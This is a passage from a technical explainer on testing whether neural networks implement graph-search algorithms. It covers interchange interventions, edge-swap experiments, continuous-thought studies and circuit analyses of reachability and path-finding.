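The intervention has to copy the visited set along with the frontier. If it copies only the frontier {b} into step 3, the visited set still contains c from the ordinary run, so the search discards c and stops. A network that runs breadth-first search would then fail the test because the test was badly designed.

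Copying too much is also a mistake. If a recurrent network's next step depends only on its activations and an unchanging input, copying *all* the activations produces the predicted shift whatever algorithm the network runs. The test is informative only if you copy the cell paired with the search state and nothing else. A failure then suggests that the network has a step counter or another copy of the state elsewhere.

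The number of steps also has to affect the network's answers. *Not All Thinking Is Created Equal* (Cheng and Zhang, 2026) describes a network trained with six latent steps that was just as accurate with five or seven, so a shift of one step might not change its answers. In that case, you could compare the later search states instead of the answers.

You can try the same test on an ordinary transformer by copying activations from one layer to the next. But a failure there is harder to interpret, because two layers may store the same state in different coordinates.

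### How far a given depth can reach

In *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search*, Ma and Sojoudi prove that a transformer's possible look-ahead grows exponentially with its number of layers. They study depth-first search with a look-ahead horizon L. At each node, the search checks whether any unvisited child is within L − 1 edges of the target, and moves to the first one that is. If there is none, it follows the ordinary depth-first rule. For every k of at least 3, they construct a k-layer transformer with

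L = 1 + 2^(k−3)

Three layers give a horizon of 2, four give 3, five give 5, six give 9 and ten give 129. On the chain, a is three edges from x, so determining from r that a leads to x requires a horizon of at least 4, and therefore five layers.

The construction follows the last schedule in the table. The first layer records which two nodes each edge connects, and the second collects everything within one hop of each node. Each of the next k − 3 layers doubles that distance, and the final layer chooses the move. The check is only yes or no, so the search may pick a child that isn't on a shortest path. Ma and Sojoudi don't claim that it makes the worst case exponentially faster.

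A construction shows that suitable weights exist, but training may not find them. Ma and Sojoudi have training results only for the two-layer version, which has no look-ahead. With enough training, it chose a valid move in all 64,325 search states they tested, which came from 300 random 16-node graphs.

Some evidence suggests that training can produce doubling. In *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth*, Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024) trained small transformers to follow pointers through a sequence. At each step, the network must find the last earlier occurrence of the current symbol and jump to the symbol after it, repeating this k times. Each added layer roughly doubled the number of jumps the networks could handle.

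Sanford and colleagues designed a construction by hand in which layers 2 to 6 look back 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 jumps. When they examined a trained six-layer network on one 16-jump input, its attention in those layers was less regular, most closely matching 1, 1, 2, 3 and 8 jumps. Another six-layer network, trained on only 1,000 examples, seemed to solve the three-jump task at one jump per layer, in layers 4, 5 and 6. So the same architecture can learn different schedules depending on its training data. However, Sanford and colleagues inferred the trained networks' schedules from attention patterns and didn't test them by intervening.

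In *The Depth Ceiling*, Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026) measured how far ahead models could learn to plan when training rewarded only the final answer. They used star graphs, in which several branches of equal length leave a central node. The model is given the edges and the end of one branch, and must output the first node on that branch and nothing else. Each training run used a single branch length, so models couldn't start with easier problems. Xu and colleagues counted a depth, or branch length, as solved if the model did detectably better than chance for at least one of the branch counts they tested.

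| Model | Greatest depth solved |
|---|---|
| Eight-layer transformer trained from scratch | 3 |
| GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B, fine-tuned | 5 |
| GPT-5.4, given examples in the prompt | 7 |

More layers didn't raise the limit for the small transformer. By the formula above, eight layers are enough for a horizon of 33, although that construction uses a less restricted form of attention. The limit therefore seems to come from what the model learns in training. Other results support this. Some fine-tuned models could handle branches of up to eight steps, even though training directly on six, seven or eight steps left them guessing. When trained to write out their reasoning, they solved 20-step problems after only 20 training updates. Saparov and colleagues, who mixed easy and hard problems in training, also got small transformers to search much further. Xu and colleagues published their results in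 April 2026, and newer models may go deeper.

The small transformer's attention maps also help in choosing a schedule. Attention concentrated on the correct branch and seemed to follow it backward from the target, so a schedule that places r's frontier in the first layer and moves outward would probably have failed on this network, even though the network does appear to search.

### Do continuous thoughts hold a frontier?

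Continuous thoughts seem ideal for finding an unrolled search, with one thought for each round, but researchers disagree about whether trained networks use them this way. Proponents claim that a thought holds several candidate nodes at once, in superposition, and that the network expands them all in parallel. Most of the networks in this dispute are trained with Coconut, a method that gradually replaces written reasoning steps with continuous thoughts.

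Zhu and colleagues argue for superposition. They compared thoughts with nodes and also measured how much attention their two-layer network gave each edge. At the first step, edges leaving a node it had already reached got an average score of 2.12, compared with 0.04 for other edges. By the fourth step, those averages were 0.29 and 0.12, while edges on the correct path got 2.23. That looks more like a search that favors promising nodes than a plain breadth-first search. When Zhu and colleagues instead trained the network to predict a random frontier node at each stage, it was still almost always right and its thoughts were similar, so the preference doesn't seem to come only from training on correct paths.

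All of this evidence is observational, but two later studies tested whether the thoughts affect the answer. In *The Illusion of Superposition?*, Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach (2026) fine-tuned four language models on the reachability task and then removed the thoughts. Accuracy fell by at most one percentage point. The final answer also dominated the thoughts from the start, which suggests that these models found it while reading the question and then carried it through the thoughts.

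In *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026) trained one version of GPT-2 with continuous thoughts. As a control, they trained another on the same sequence of lessons but replaced the thoughts with fixed learned tokens, so it had no feedback. Both versions showed the supposed signs of breadth-first search, with growing probability on nodes that lead to the target. Changing the order of the lessons reversed the pattern even with the feedback in place. The pattern therefore seems to depend more on the lessons than on a loop that expands a frontier.

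| Network | Source | Accuracy with thoughts | Accuracy without |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, fine-tuned | Rizvi-Martel and colleagues | 99.0% | 99.0% |
| GPT-2, fine-tuned | Aswal and colleagues | 98.0% | 97.8% |
| GPT-2, fixed tokens instead of thoughts | Aswal and colleagues | 95.4% | 95.6% |
| Two layers, from scratch | Rizvi-Martel and colleagues | 94.5% | 13.8% |
| Twelve layers, from scratch | Rizvi-Martel and colleagues | 91.2% | 34.1% |

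A network that can answer correctly without its thoughts may still use them when they are present, so Aswal and colleagues also copied activations between runs on different puzzles. Restoring the original activations at the question's positions largely brought back the original answer, while restoring all the thoughts did almost nothing. This is good evidence that the network doesn't read its answer from the thoughts. It is weaker evidence that the early thoughts don't encode a search frontier, because a frontier copied into a different graph wouldn't necessarily lead to the original answer.

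The thoughts had some effect on the model's answers. Greatly amplifying the directions in them that most affected the model's error changed more answers than amplifying random directions did. On arithmetic problems, removing the thoughts cut accuracy from 35.7% to 7.7%. Aswal and colleagues therefore describe the thoughts' influence as a matter of degree.

Much of the disagreement comes from studying different networks. Zhu and colleagues trained theirs from scratch, and when Rizvi-Martel and colleagues did the same, they too found thoughts that gave weight to several possible next nodes. Aswal and colleagues studied only models that already had ordinary language training. But training from scratch isn't enough by itself. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues also varied the network's shape while keeping its size at about 15 million weights. Without thoughts, a wide two-layer network fell from 96.0%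 to 30.9%, while a narrow twelve-layer network fell only from 72.4% to 70.0%.

The case for superposition is therefore weak for fine-tuned models and much stronger for wide, shallow networks trained from scratch. Even there, the large drops in accuracy show that the network needs its thoughts, but not that it uses them as a search state. An accuracy of 13.8% is far below the 50% you would get by guessing between the two candidates, so removing the thoughts may disrupt the network's ability to answer at all. A better test would replace a thought that combines r and a with one that combines r and e, much as Cheng and Zhang did in a related network, and check whether the answer changes from x to y.

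## Inputs that tell equivalent search algorithms apart

Algorithms that always give the same answers can still react differently when you interrupt them and replace their stored values. To tell them apart this way, you need pairs of graphs for which the replacement would lead the algorithms to different results.

### Swapping one edge on each chain

Take the two chains as the base graph again. To make a source graph, swap the destinations of the d-th edge on each chain. With d = 2, the edges a → b and e → f become a → f and e → b:

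r → a → f → h → y

s → e → b → c → x

The base and the source have the same root and candidates, and each node has the same number of incoming and outgoing edges in both, but the answer is x in the base and y in the source. An interchange copies an algorithm's search state from the source to the base after t steps. The table shows the earliest step at which the interchange changes the base answer to y.

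| Algorithm | d = 1 | d = 2 | d = 3 | d = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward frontier | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Backward labelling | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Doubling, three steps | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Answer found in advance | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In backward labelling, x and y start with their own names as labels. In every round, each unlabelled node takes the label of the node it leads to, and r's final label is the answer. The doubling search stores a reachable set for every node, covering one hop after the first step, two after the second and four after the third. You copy only r's set. In the last row, the network has computed the answer before the first step and only carries it through the later steps.

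For the backward entry at d = 3, the source is r → a → b → h → y and s → e → f → c → x. After one round, c has the label x and h has the label y on both the source and the base graph, so copying the labels changes nothing. In the second round, b takes y from h on the source but x from c on the base graph. Copying the labels after this round therefore gives b the label y in the base run. Node a then takes y from b in round 3, and r takes it from a in round 4. The answer is y, so the entry is 2.

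For the doubling entry at d = 4, the source is r → a → b → c → y. After two steps, r's set is {a, b} on both graphs, so copying it has no effect. In the third step, r adds everything within two hops of a or b, which on the source is c and y. Copying the set {a, b, c, y} after step 3 therefore gives the answer y. A forward frontier is still {c} on both graphs after step 3 and differs only after step 4. The d = 4 column is the only one in which the two algorithms have different entries. On longer chains, they differ in more columns. With eight edges, the forward entries run from 1 to 8, while the doubling entries are 1, 2, 3, 3, 4, 4, 4, 4.

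The doubling search has to stop after exactly three steps. If you swap the second edges and copy r's set after step 2, the set is {a, f}. The third step adds y but not x. A fourth would also add x, so the search would find both candidates.

Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) took a similar approach in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, where the task is to work out the final order of objects after a series of rearrangements. Before testing any network, they derived the pattern that patching should produce under each of four algorithms. One algorithm applies the rearrangements one at a time, and another combines neighboring ones into ever longer blocks, much like doubling. The trained networks matched the pattern for either this second algorithm or a variant that first works out whether the total number of swaps is odd or even. Li and colleagues found no sign of the one-at-a-time algorithm,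 although the networks could in theory have implemented it.

### Informative and uninformative pairs

Which entries you test affects whether you can tell forward and backward search apart. If you copy the state only after step 4, the answer changes to y for every d under both algorithms, so a network running either one would get a perfect score for both.

Pairs on which the algorithm predicts no change inflate the IIA. If 120 of 200 pairs are like this, a network that the intervention doesn't affect still scores at least 60% if it solves those 120 base puzzles. Researchers should therefore report the score on the other pairs, which Geiger and colleagues call "impactful", separately. A network that matches the algorithm on 180 of the 200 pairs has an IIA of 90%, but if those 180 include all 120 no-change pairs, it matches on only 60 of the 80 impactful ones, or 75%.

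One remedy is to use only impactful pairs, so that a successful swap always changes the answer. *Inference and Verbalization Functions During In-Context Learning* (2024) does this for language models, but it discards evidence that could separate rival algorithms. If you swap the fourth edges and copy the state after step 1, forward search predicts no change, so the pair is uninformative in the usual sense, but backward search predicts y. If the network still outputs x, that is strong evidence against backward search. Whether a pair is informative therefore depends on which two hypotheses you're comparing.

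There are 16 combinations of edge and step on the two chains. Forward and backward search predict different results for eight of them. Both predict that the answer changes for six and stays the same for two. A network running a perfect backward search would therefore score 50% when tested as a forward search, if you tested all 16 combinations equally often.

The reachability task has only two possible answers, so a single interchange can divide the rivals into at most two groups. With more possible answers, you can do better. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, asked language models about lists such as "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, Tim loves tea". The base question asks what Tim loves. In the source list, Ann comes second and loves pie, and the question is about her. Copying the model's state from the source to the base should give:

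- "jam" if the model looks up the second position,
- "ale" if it looks up Ann,
- "pie" if it follows a direct pointer to the word "pie",
- "tea" if the state has no effect.

One swap therefore separates four hypotheses. However, it can't distinguish a pointer from a finished answer, because "pie" is also the answer to the source question. Gur-Arieh and colleagues needed another experiment to tell the two apart. The first interchange on the two chains, which swapped the first edges, had the same weakness. The deeper swaps in the edge-swap table avoid it.

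### Five networks trained on the same graphs

Cheng and Zhang used edge swaps on trained networks. They trained five variants of a four-layer transformer from scratch on the same 400,000 reachability problems, in which the correct candidate was 3 to 6 hops from the root. They tested the networks on problems with 7 to 12 hops.

| Variant | Before answering | Accuracy on 7–12 hops | Shortcut it relied on |
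|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | Does nothing extra | Low | Candidates' incoming edges |
| Pause-token | Processes six identical filler tokens | Low | Candidates' incoming edges |
| Chain-of-thought | Writes out the shortest path | Lowest | Edges at the root's successors |
| Full-latent | Produces six continuous thoughts | High | Little effect found |
| Bottleneck-latent | Produces six continuous thoughts, then answers from these alone | Highest | Little effect found |

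Neither latent variant saw any worked solutions in training. On problems of 3 to 6 hops, both were almost perfect and the pause-token network was close behind, so these problems alone would have made three quite different networks look alike.

To find the shortcuts, Cheng and Zhang built matched pairs of graphs. In their training graphs, the correct candidate tended to have fewer incoming edges than the wrong one. They redirected one or two edges outside the solution path to either the correct or the wrong candidate, without changing the answer. This strongly affected the accuracy of the direct and pause-token networks. A second set of pairs moved edges between the root's two successors. The chain-of-thought network tended to choose the successor with fewer incoming and more outgoing edges, and often got the final answer wrong as a result. The generator for the longer problems gives each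 candidate exactly one incoming edge, so the first shortcut doesn't work on them, which probably explains much of the drop in accuracy.

The edge-swap tests used 8-hop problems with two matching chains. They replaced the network's continuous thought with the one from the source graph, one step at a time, leaving everything before it unchanged and letting the network compute the remaining thoughts. In the bottleneck network, shallow swaps changed the answer from the early steps on, and deeper swaps changed it only at later steps, as predicted in the forward row of the table. The pattern was less clear in the full-latent network and absent in the pause-token one.

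The match with the forward row can't be exact, because six thoughts have to cover eight hops. Cheng and Zhang call this a "soft" iteration, in which one step can handle more than one hop. They add that this would also explain why the bottleneck network tolerates one thought more or fewer, while the full-latent network did worse with five thoughts and the pause-token network did worse with seven. This is fairly weak evidence, because any search that finishes early and keeps its result would also tolerate small changes in the number of thoughts.

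The softness could also come from averaging over graphs. Wu, Hu and Zhang (2026), in *Shared Weights, Selected Computations*, found that a single looped transformer advanced mainly one node per loop on some paths and two on others. If the bottleneck network did this, a swap at the third edge would change some answers at step 2 and the rest at step 3, and the average would look gradual even if every search were strict. Testing this would require checking when the answer changes for each pair.

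Cheng and Zhang copied the whole thought and didn't learn an alignment map, so a flexible map can't explain their results. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) compares the two approaches at the point where a network reads off its answer. There, copying the whole state gave the predicted answer 93% to 97% of the time, depending on the model, which is the network's own accuracy on the source inputs. Swaps along directions learned by distributed alignment search reached a median of 96% to 100% under the usual training objective, so some of them were more accurate than the network itself. But copying a whole thought doesn't show which part of it holds the search state, or what else it holds.

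### The eight-component circuit

Cheng and Zhang also looked for the parts of the bottleneck network that do the searching. Each update involves 20 components, with four attention heads and one MLP in each of four layers. They replaced these components one at a time with their average outputs, and stopped when replacing any more would have made the network fail either of two requirements. The reduced network had to choose the same candidate as the full network at least 90% of the time, and account for at least 80% of the variation in how strongly the full network preferred one candidate to the other.

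Pruning left eight components, which agreed with the full network 91.9% of the time and accounted for 83.7% of the variation. On 7- to 12-hop problems not used in the pruning, agreement was 90.9%. It fell to 52.7% with only the other twelve components, and was 55.8% for random sets of eight. Guessing would give about 50%.

They also repeated the edge swaps on the circuit. When they swapped the fourth edge of an 8-hop problem, copying the thought at the best step raised the share of answers that switched by 63.9% in the circuit and 69.9% in the full network. Random sets of eight components showed almost no effect. Edge swaps are a much better check than accuracy alone, though an ideal forward search would have switched nearly every answer.

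One attention head in the last layer seems to do the lookup. For a premise "A is B", changing A affected the answer mainly through the head's keys, which determine where it attends, while changing B affected it mainly through the head's values, which determine what it copies. A head that finds an edge by its starting node and retrieves the node at the other end would behave this way. The last layer's MLP then helps incorporate the result into the next thought.

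### Which rivals remain

The results don't fit the idea that a network relied only on how many edges each node has. The edge swaps don't change those numbers, so such a network would give the same answer for both graphs in a pair. The results also don't fit the idea that the bottleneck network found its answer while reading the problem, because copying the first thought would then have been enough at every depth.

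Backward search is a more serious rival, because trained networks sometimes learn it. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer Trained on a Symbolic Multi-Step Reasoning Task*, Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024) trained a six-layer transformer to find paths in trees and found that it climbed from the goal toward the root, one level per layer. Causal scrubbing preserved almost all of the network's performance on paths of up to five edges. Saparov and colleagues examined two of their own networks and found that one seemed to search backward, while the other showed signs of searching in both directions. They suspect the random starting weights may determine which direction a network learns.

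Cheng and Zhang tested for backward search only by correlation. They compared the thoughts with the set of nodes a given number of steps behind either candidate and found no consistent match. But this set doesn't record which candidate each node leads to. One step back on the two chains, it is {c, h} whether or not you swap the last edges, so it couldn't determine the answer. Their edge swaps are better evidence against backward search, because backward labelling in the thoughts would have made the deepest swaps take effect first, and the opposite happened.

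The network could still be searching from both ends. The candidates come after the graph in the prompt, so the network can gather information about what leads to them before its first thought. Cheng and Zhang found that the network's choice of candidate depended on a match between the current thought and this information. The network's preference for the correct candidate weakened when they replaced the attention queries, which come from the thought, with queries from a search that started at the other root. It also weakened when they replaced the candidates' keys with keys from a graph in which the two candidates had swapped places. Making both replacements restored the preference. The network may therefore search forward only until its thoughts reach nodes that it has already linked to a candidate.

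Repeated doubling is unlikely, because the activations for the graph stay fixed once the network has read it, and the other nodes' reachable sets can't grow from one thought to the next. The network could still have merged a few hops in advance. Edge swaps also can't distinguish a thought that holds only the frontier from one that holds everything reached so far, since both predict the forward row when the number of steps is fixed.

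### Choosing the next experiment

Two interchanges are enough to separate the four algorithms in the table, so you don't need to run all 16 combinations. The first interchange swaps the fourth edges and copies the state after step 1. If the answer changes, only backward labelling and the answer found in advance are left, and swapping the first edges and copying after step 1 separates them. If the answer doesn't change, forward search and doubling are left, and swapping the fourth edges again but copying after step 3 changes the answer only under doubling.

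Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues (2026) turn this idea into a general procedure in *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models*. The procedure starts with all the candidate models that fit the ordinary data. It repeatedly picks an intervention on which at least two of them disagree, by default the one that takes the fewest resources, and discards the models that predicted the wrong result. It stops when no intervention within a chosen resource limit separates the remaining models. If the true model was among the candidates, every remaining model agrees with the real system on every intervention within the limit, including those nobody ran. Khanzadeh and colleagues also prove that separating C groups of models with yes-or-no results takes at least log₂ C interventions in the worst case, so two is the minimum for four algorithms.

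Collecting more ordinary answers can't replace these experiments. Forward and backward search disagree on 8 of the 16 combinations, so any predictions based on ordinary answers alone must be wrong on at least 4 of the 16 for one of the two algorithms. Khanzadeh and colleagues prove a general version of this bound, which holds for any amount of data.

The procedure was tested on images of three handwritten digits in which the ink color always matched the size of the number. Ordinary image networks trained on up to 60,000 of these images made no mistakes on new ones. But after a single digit was edited, their answers differed from the shape-based label 26% of the time, because they had learned to go by color. In 15 networks built so that one internal unit summarized each digit, the procedure needed an average of 13.6 edits per image to establish how the network would respond to every edit within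 the limit. It was right in all 1,728 runs in which the true model was among the candidates.

If the true model isn't among the candidates, the procedure can fail without warning. If a network ignored its search state, neither of the two interchanges above would change its answer, so you would conclude that it runs a forward search. Something similar happened with three other image networks, which bypassed a unit that every candidate model relied on. The unit did the same thing in every candidate, so the procedure never tested it. At the widest limit, 97% of the runs that could directly set the unit ended with a false guarantee.

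As a remedy, Khanzadeh and colleagues propose also testing the surviving model on random interventions. Twenty of these exposed 69% of the false guarantees. On the two chains, forward search predicts a changed answer for 10 of the 16 combinations, so testing five random ones would have a more than 99% chance of exposing a network that ignores its state.

The rule for discarding candidate algorithms also has to be less strict for real search networks. Because a single wrong prediction eliminates a candidate, none of the four algorithms would pass a test on the bottleneck network, where even the best transplant left many of the answers unchanged. It makes more sense to compare how often each algorithm predicts the result correctly, using only the combinations of edge and step for which their predictions differ.

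## Intervening on frontiers and reachable sets

Cheng and Zhang copied whole continuous thoughts from one run to another, so their swaps can't show whether a thought holds only the frontier or every node reached so far. Distinguishing the two requires changing what the thought records about a single node.

### One variable for each node and round

Until now, each frontier has been one variable whose value is a set. You can split it into yes-or-no variables. Let F(v,k) be 1 if node v is on the frontier after round k, and let U(v,k) be 1 if the search has reached v by then. Breadth-first search computes them like this:

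F(v,k+1) = 1 if U(v,k) = 0 and some edge u → v has F(u,k) = 1, and 0 otherwise

U(v,k+1) = max( U(v,k), F(v,k+1) )

The two chains have ten nodes, so four rounds give 40 frontier variables instead of four. A network passes this more detailed test only if changing each variable separately has the predicted effect.

Researchers also have to specify which set they mean. Cheng and Zhang define the frontier after k rounds as every node at the end of a route of exactly k edges from the root. Suppose the edges are r → a, r → b and a → b. By their definition, the frontier is {a, b} after one round and {b} after two, because r → a → b has two edges. A search with a visited set has already reached b, so its frontier after two rounds is empty. The reachable set, which contains every node reached so far, is {r, a, b} after both rounds.

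Cheng and Zhang found that puzzles with similar frontiers tended to have similar thoughts, but describe the network as expanding a reachable set. The similarities can't show whether a thought holds only the frontier or the whole reachable set, because a thought that holds the reachable set also contains the frontier.

### Changing one node or the whole set

Suppose you interrupt a search on the two chains after two rounds, when the frontier is {b} and the reachable set is {r, a, b}. One search stores only the frontier, while another stores the reachable set and follows the edges out of every node in that set in each round. In the last row of the table, the source is the graph from the first interchange, which contains the path r → e → f → h → y.

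| Change after round 2 | Search that stores the frontier | Search that stores the reachable set |
|---|---|---|
| None | x in round 4 | x in round 4 |
| Remove b | Never reaches x | x in round 5 |
| Remove a | Nothing to remove | x in round 4 |
| Add c | x in round 3 | x in round 3 |
| Add f | x and y in round 4 | x and y in round 4 |
| Replace b with f | y in round 4 | y in round 4, x in round 5 |
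| Copy the whole set from the source | y in round 4 | y in round 4, x in round 6 |

Removing b distinguishes the two searches most clearly. If the search keeps a reachable set, the set still contains a, which leads to b, so the next round puts b back and the search finishes one round late. If the search keeps a frontier, removing b leaves it empty and the search stops. Copying the whole set gives the same answer in round 4 under both searches, and their results differ only if the network keeps running.

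Some of these changes leave the task without an answer. Adding f, for example, makes the search reach both candidates at once. In such cases you can check whether the network's preference for x over y disappears. Adding c has a clearer result, because a search stopped after three rounds normally doesn't reach x, but does when c is added.

*Emergence of Superposition* (2025) gives a formula for how a continuous thought changes in a simplified network. If node v has weight λ(v) in the current thought, its weight in the next one is

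λ(v) + μ × (the sum of λ(u) over all edges u → v)

where μ is a positive constant. Each node keeps its weight and passes some on to the nodes it leads to. If μ = 1 and the search starts with weight 1 on r, then after four steps r, a, b, c and x have the weights 1, 4, 6, 4 and 1. If you remove b after the second step, they end up as 1, 4, 5, 2 and 0, and x gets its first weight in the fifth step. This matches the reachable-set column. The theorem behind the formula covers only thoughts that give positive weight to exactly the nodes within reach, so applying it to an edited thought is an extrapolation.

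The formula also shows how one thought could hold both the frontier and the reachable set. After two steps, r, a and b have the weights 1, 2μ and μ². If μ is 10, these are 1, 20 and 100, so the frontier node b stands out, as frontier nodes do in the network that Zhu and colleagues trained. To get yes-or-no variables from such weights, you need a threshold. In the construction in *Unrolled Flow Models for Reasoning* (2026), a node's weight is positive exactly when the root can reach it, so the natural threshold is zero.

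### States that no search produces

On the base graph, r doesn't lead to f, so an ordinary search from r never puts f on its frontier. The rules for breadth-first search don't depend on how a node got onto the frontier, so they still predict that f leads to h. A trained network might also check whether any reached node leads to f, and ignore f if none does. Such a network would fail the test even though it runs breadth-first search on every ordinary input.

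It therefore makes sense to report changes that give a reachable set separately from changes that don't. Adding c to {r, a, b} gives a set that the same search reaches one round later, and removing b gives the set from one round earlier. Adding f gives a set that no search from r on this graph reaches. If a network passes only on the sets an ordinary run can reach, that supports a partial abstraction.

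The chain puzzles are poorly suited to single-node tests. Ten nodes have 1,024 possible subsets, but the frontier on a chain never has more than one node. A network trained on these puzzles could store a single name instead of a separate variable for each node. Adding a second node to the frontier would then put the network in a state that never occurred in training, so the training graphs need to branch.

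### Parent pointers

A search that has to return a path needs to know how it reached each node. Take this graph, where c can be reached through a or b:

r → a → c → x, r → b → c, and r → d

If the search expands a first, it records a as c's parent. Once it reaches x, it follows the parents back through c and a to r. Changing c's parent to b should change the path to r → b → c → x and leave every frontier and reachable set unchanged.

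A network can also find the right path without storing parents, by choosing at each node a neighbor that still leads to the goal. To tell the two methods apart, you could set c's stored parent to d, which has no edge to c. Only a network that follows stored parents should then output the impossible path r → d → c → x.

### Backward chaining in trees

In a tree, every node except the root has exactly one incoming edge, so the list of edges already gives each one's parent. Brinkmann and colleagues trained their network to write out the path from the root to a given leaf, using 150,000 random trees of 16 nodes with the edges in shuffled order. It got the whole path right on 99.7% of 15,000 new trees.

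The first of the network's six layers copies the name of each edge's starting node to the position of its end node. Each of the five later layers has an attention head that can find the edge ending at the current node and retrieve that edge's starting node. Brinkmann and colleagues call these deduction heads, and the five together can climb five edges.

They tested this with causal scrubbing. If the head in layer ℓ writes the node ℓ − 1 edges above the goal, you should be able to replace its output with the output from any other tree that has the same node in that position, without making the network's predictions worse. This worked on paths of up to five edges. On longer paths it still worked for most of the heads in the first four layers, but replacing the outputs of the heads in the last two layers made the network confidently wrong, so those heads must also do something else.

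On longer paths, the network climbs from several nodes in parallel. It stores the partial paths at positions whose original content it no longer needs, such as commas, and then joins paths that overlap. When Brinkmann and colleagues overwrote these positions with activations from other trees, there was no effect for paths of up to four edges, a minimal effect at five and a large effect beyond that. The network also has a fallback heuristic of favoring children of the current node that aren't leaves.

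This is strong evidence that the heads carry the right node and little else that matters. But scrubbing always put back the *same* node, so it didn't test whether a different node would send the network somewhere else. To test that, you could join the two chains into one tree by adding the edge r → e:

r → a → b → c → x and r → e → f → h → y

The head in layer 3 should write b when the goal is x. If you replace its output with its output from a run where the goal is y, the next head receives f instead. That head should then look up e, and the network should start its path with e instead of a. The test on the stored partial paths has the same gap, because it measured only how much the preference for the correct node weakened.

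The result also provides little evidence about sets. This backward search climbs the tree from the goal one node at a time, so its frontier never holds more than one node. The detailed analysis covered only inputs that listed edges from the leaves upward, although preliminary checks suggested similar mechanisms for other orders.

Later work supports the general picture from these 2024 findings. *Deductive Logic in Language Models* (2025) describes another six-layer network that works out the whole backward path at the last position of the prompt before it writes the first node. When the path is too long for that, it also merges partial paths in its last layers. *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) proves that training can produce backward chaining in a single layer if the network writes down each step.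 To give the path from root to goal, this network first writes it backward and then reverses it. One attention head finds the next node, and another tracks whether the network has reached the root.

### Merging reachable sets

The networks that Saparov and colleagues trained in 2024 do seem to store sets, one for each node, so the causal model needs a variable for each pair of nodes. Let R(u,v,k) be 1 if u's set contains v after k merges. If every merge used the largest sets available, the rule would be

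R(u,v,k+1) = 1 if R(u,v,k) = 1, or if some node w has R(u,w,k) = 1 and R(w,v,k) = 1

Saparov and colleagues didn't start by assigning these variables to parts of the network. They reconstructed the computation separately for each puzzle:

1. Run the network normally and record its activations and attention weights.
2. Change the attention weights one at a time, either to zero or to the largest value in the same row. Keep those that noticeably affect the answer or a later weight that does.
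3. For each weight kept, rename a node in the input or blank out a position, and see whether the match that determines the weight changes. This shows what information the weight depends on.
4. Trace that information from the first layer to the answer, and drop any step that doesn't connect.

They did this for 2,000 puzzles, 100 for each search distance. A puzzle counted as explained if an unbroken series of merges connected every node on the path to the answer. Merging explained almost all the puzzles in trained networks. The same analysis found no merging in a network with random weights, so the method doesn't find merging in every network.

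A puzzle can count as explained even if the network also uses another method to solve it. The analysis discards attention steps that are neither merges nor copies from nodes reachable from the start or goal. Saparov and colleagues accept that the network may also use other algorithms or heuristics alongside merging on some puzzles.

Changing an attention weight is also different from exchanging a reachable set. Setting a weight to zero is an ablation, and the only prediction is that the network will become less sure of its answer. Renaming a node is closer to a single-node test, because it can show that the network's use of a stored set depends on that node. But step 3 measures the effect on one attention weight, with the earlier attention held fixed, and there is no prediction of a new answer.

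An interchange could do that. On the joined tree, with r as the start and x as the goal, the next node should be a. The source has the last edges swapped, so that c leads to y and h leads to x. Once the sets stored at a and e extend as far as x and y, copying both sets from the source should make the network answer e, because e's set now contains x and a's doesn't. Copying only one set would make either both neighbors or neither seem to lead to x.

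Many of the merges didn't use the largest sets available, so the rule for R above would predict some sets that the network doesn't have. An accurate causal model would need extra variables specifying which sets each layer merges. Saparov and colleagues point out that the network had more layers than it needed, so training put no pressure on it to merge as fast as possible. They think this also explains why a network trained on distances of up to 12 could handle 13 and 14 but nothing longer.

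The more recent *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* constructs a transformer with separate quantities for whether a node is a child of the current node, how often the search has visited it, and whether it leads to the goal within the look-ahead distance. Raising one child's visit count from 0 to 1 should make the network skip that child. No one has shown that Saparov's networks have separate variables like these.

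### Paths found by distance

A network can also find short paths without a frontier. In *Spectral Journey*, Cohen, Gromov and colleagues (2025) trained two-layer transformers to write shortest paths on undirected graphs of up to ten nodes. They found no sign of the traditional step-by-step methods. They propose that the network uses a method they call Spectral Line Navigation, in which it gives similar coordinates to edges that are near each other in the graph, then always moves along the edge that seems closest to the target.

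The coordinates come from a matrix with one row and one column per edge. It has 1 on the diagonal, −1/√(dᵢdⱼ) wherever edges i and j share a node, and 0 elsewhere, where dᵢ is the number of other edges that edge i touches. The eigenvectors of this matrix for its smallest nonzero eigenvalues supply the coordinates. Here is the method on the graph q – r – a – b – x, using one eigenvector:

| Edge | q–r | r–a | a–b | b–x |
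|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinate | 1 | 0.71 | −0.71 | −1 |

We get from r to x by comparing the edges at r with the edge at x, which has coordinate −1. The edge q–r is 2 away from it and r–a is 1.71 away, so the first move is to a. The same comparison then leads to b and x.

The network got 99.42% of the test problems right, and the method got 99.32% when Cohen and colleagues ran it as an ordinary program. The scores are close, but the two could fail on different problems. The 99.32% also seems to depend on choosing the number of eigenvectors for each graph, because one was enough for about 80% of the graphs and the researchers used more for the rest.

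The internal evidence is mostly correlational. In the version with four attention heads, distances between the network's representations of edges correlated at 0.92 with distances in the eigenvector coordinates. Cohen and colleagues also predicted that a network would need at least as many activations per position as a graph has edges, which is up to 45 for ten nodes. Networks with 64 or more learned the task and one with 32 failed, though it succeeded when graphs had at most 25 edges. These results fit the prediction, but any algorithm that keeps every edge separate might need as many activations.

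You could test the method directly by exchanging the coordinates of q–r and r–a while the network is at r. The network should then move to q, away from the target.

A network can identify reachable nodes without error by using stored distances. *MINAR* (2026) examines a graph neural network, which passes information along the edges of a graph, trained jointly to compute shortest-path distances and to identify which nodes the source can reach. The network made no reachability mistakes on the test graphs. It determined whether each node was reachable by multiplying the node's stored distance by a negative weight and comparing the result with a threshold. A probe for the reachable set would succeed on this network, but you would change the stored distance to change the network's answer about a node.

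### A graph search in Llama-3.1

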